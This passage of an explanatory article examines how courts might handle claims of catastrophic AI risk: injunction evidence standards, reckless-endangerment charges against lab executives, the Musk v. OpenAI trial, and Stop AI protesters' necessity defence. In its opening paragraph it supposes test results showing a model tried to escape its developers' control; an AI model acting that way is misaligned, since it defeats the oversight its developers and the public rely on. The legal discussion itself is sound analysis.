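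The Wilsonville experts could explain step by step how chemicals would get through sinking ground into the water supply. A state suing an AI lab would need comparable evidence, such as test results showing that a particular model tried to escape its developers' control and could have succeeded. With that evidence, the state might persuade a judge to stop the lab from releasing or running the model. A general argument that AGI is dangerous would probably fail. The judge might also conclude that the legislature should decide such an important question.

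Some states make it a crime to recklessly endanger other people. Under the Model Penal Code, which many states have used as a guide, a person is guilty if they recklessly do something that may put someone in danger of death or serious injury. Acting recklessly means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who had publicly estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone could hardly deny knowing about the risk. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the risk was real and that taking it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The executive would reply that the lab was following the industry's usual precautions and that its product might cure diseases.

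Prosecutors normally bring this charge over familiar dangers, such as firing a gun near a crowd or fleeing from the police at high speed. Juries know from experience that these kill people, but nobody has that kind of experience with AGI. Prosecutors are also more comfortable bringing charges once somebody has died. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the alleged use of ChatGPT to help plan a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. A case about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet would be much harder to bring.

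### When AI catastrophe came up in court anyway

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. His first complaint described AGI as a grave threat to humanity. It also asked a California court to declare that GPT-4 was already AGI, because OpenAI's licence to Microsoft didn't cover AGI. He withdrew that complaint and filed another in federal court.

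When Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited testimony about the threat that AI might pose to human survival. Jurors heard little of the wider argument of Musk's expert witness, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about that threat for years. The judge's approach made sense, because the jurors had to decide what OpenAI's leaders had promised and whether they had broken those promises, which did not depend on how dangerous OpenAI's technology was. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, with no court having decided whether GPT-4 was AGI.

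Members of Stop AI, a protest group that wants governments to ban AGI, tried to make AGI's danger the issue in court. Police had arrested several of them for blocking the doors of OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The protesters planned to plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. In November 2025 an investigator from the city's public defender's office served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to testify while he was speaking on stage.

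California's version of the defence requires defendants to show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, that they had no adequate legal alternative, that they didn't create a greater danger, and that a reasonable person would also have thought the act necessary. The protesters could quote AI executives to show that their fear was reasonable. They would have more trouble showing that there was an emergency, since nobody can say when the catastrophe would happen, and that they had no legal alternative, since they could lobby or campaign. Their defence would also be weaker because blocking a door for an hour does very little to prevent AGI.

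Federal courts have been especially strict with protesters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), an appeals court ruled that people who break one law to protest against a different policy cannot use the necessity defence. The Stop AI protesters could argue that this ruling doesn't cover them because they blocked the company they considered dangerous. They could also cite the case of Ken Ward, a climate activist who closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State. In 2019 a state appeals court overturned his burglary conviction because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity to the jury.

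No appeals court appears to have decided whether fear of AI can support the defence. Even if a jury acquitted the protesters because it believed them, the acquittal would not bind other courts, and OpenAI could lawfully go on building the same system.
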